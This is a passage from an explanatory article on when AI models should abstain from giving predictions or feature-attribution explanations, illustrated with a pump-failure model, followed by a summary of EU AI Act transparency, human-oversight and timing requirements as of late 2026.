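Designers could also leave out an explanation that is likely to be wrong. NIST's principle of knowledge limits applies a similar idea to predictions. Phillips and colleagues give the example of software that identifies birds. It should not name a species if the photo shows an apple, which is outside the software's purpose, or a bird too blurred to identify. The software should instead report why it gave no answer. A pump model should likewise give no score for a compressor, or for a type of pump it has too little data on.

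This principle concerds confidence in the output, not in the explanation. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes REX, a method that makes a model abstain when it cannot explain its output satisfactorily. REX learns to detect explanations that don't reflect the model's reasoning, and explanations that users find unsatisfactory or inconsistent with their own reasoning. Its training data include both machine and human judgements of explanation quality.

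If human ratings outweighed the other judgements, a filter could learn to remove faithful explanations that look odd and keep plausible ones that are false.

REX withholds the prediction as well as the explanation, which may be too drastic for operators. In the study by Papantonis and Belle, people benefited from the model's prediction and confidence even without SHAP charts, so an engineer would probably do better with an unexplained score than with no score.

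Withholding only the list also has a drawback. In the audit of 1,000 explanations, 200 had a stated confidence of 40%. Leaving out those 200 lists would raise the share of displayed lists that are correct from 74% to 82.5%, but it would hide 80 correct lists along with 120 wrong ones.

The best response to a weak explanation depends on why it is weak. Often it is enough to show features as tied, draw more samples or warn that the training data included few similar pumps. Withholding the list of top features makes most sense when it fails a fidelity test. The screen should then state that no reliable explanation is available, so that the engineer doesn't mistake the missing list for a display fault.

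### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and safety components in critical infrastructure among its examples.

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers (the organisations that use them) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the expected level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not mention feature attributions, so a provider could probably comply without them. But a list of top features that regularly misled operators would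 be hard to reconcile with the duty to make the output interpretable.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The study of fraud analysts gives some support to the point about design, since some versions of the Shapley list made people more confident without making them reliably more accurate. Telling analysts about automation bias would not have changed what was on their screens.

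Neither article applies yet, as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

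These rules may not cover the pump model. Under the European Union's amendments, a system used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that only helps schedule repairs would probably be exempt, while one that warns of a dangerous leak might not be. The amendments also moved machinery, which would usually include a motor-driven pump, to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

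Under the European Union's amended text, providers and deployers of AI systems at any level of risk must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Official technical standards would help providers tell whether they comply, because the Act presumes that systems that meet the standards also meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had been published by that month, and the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.
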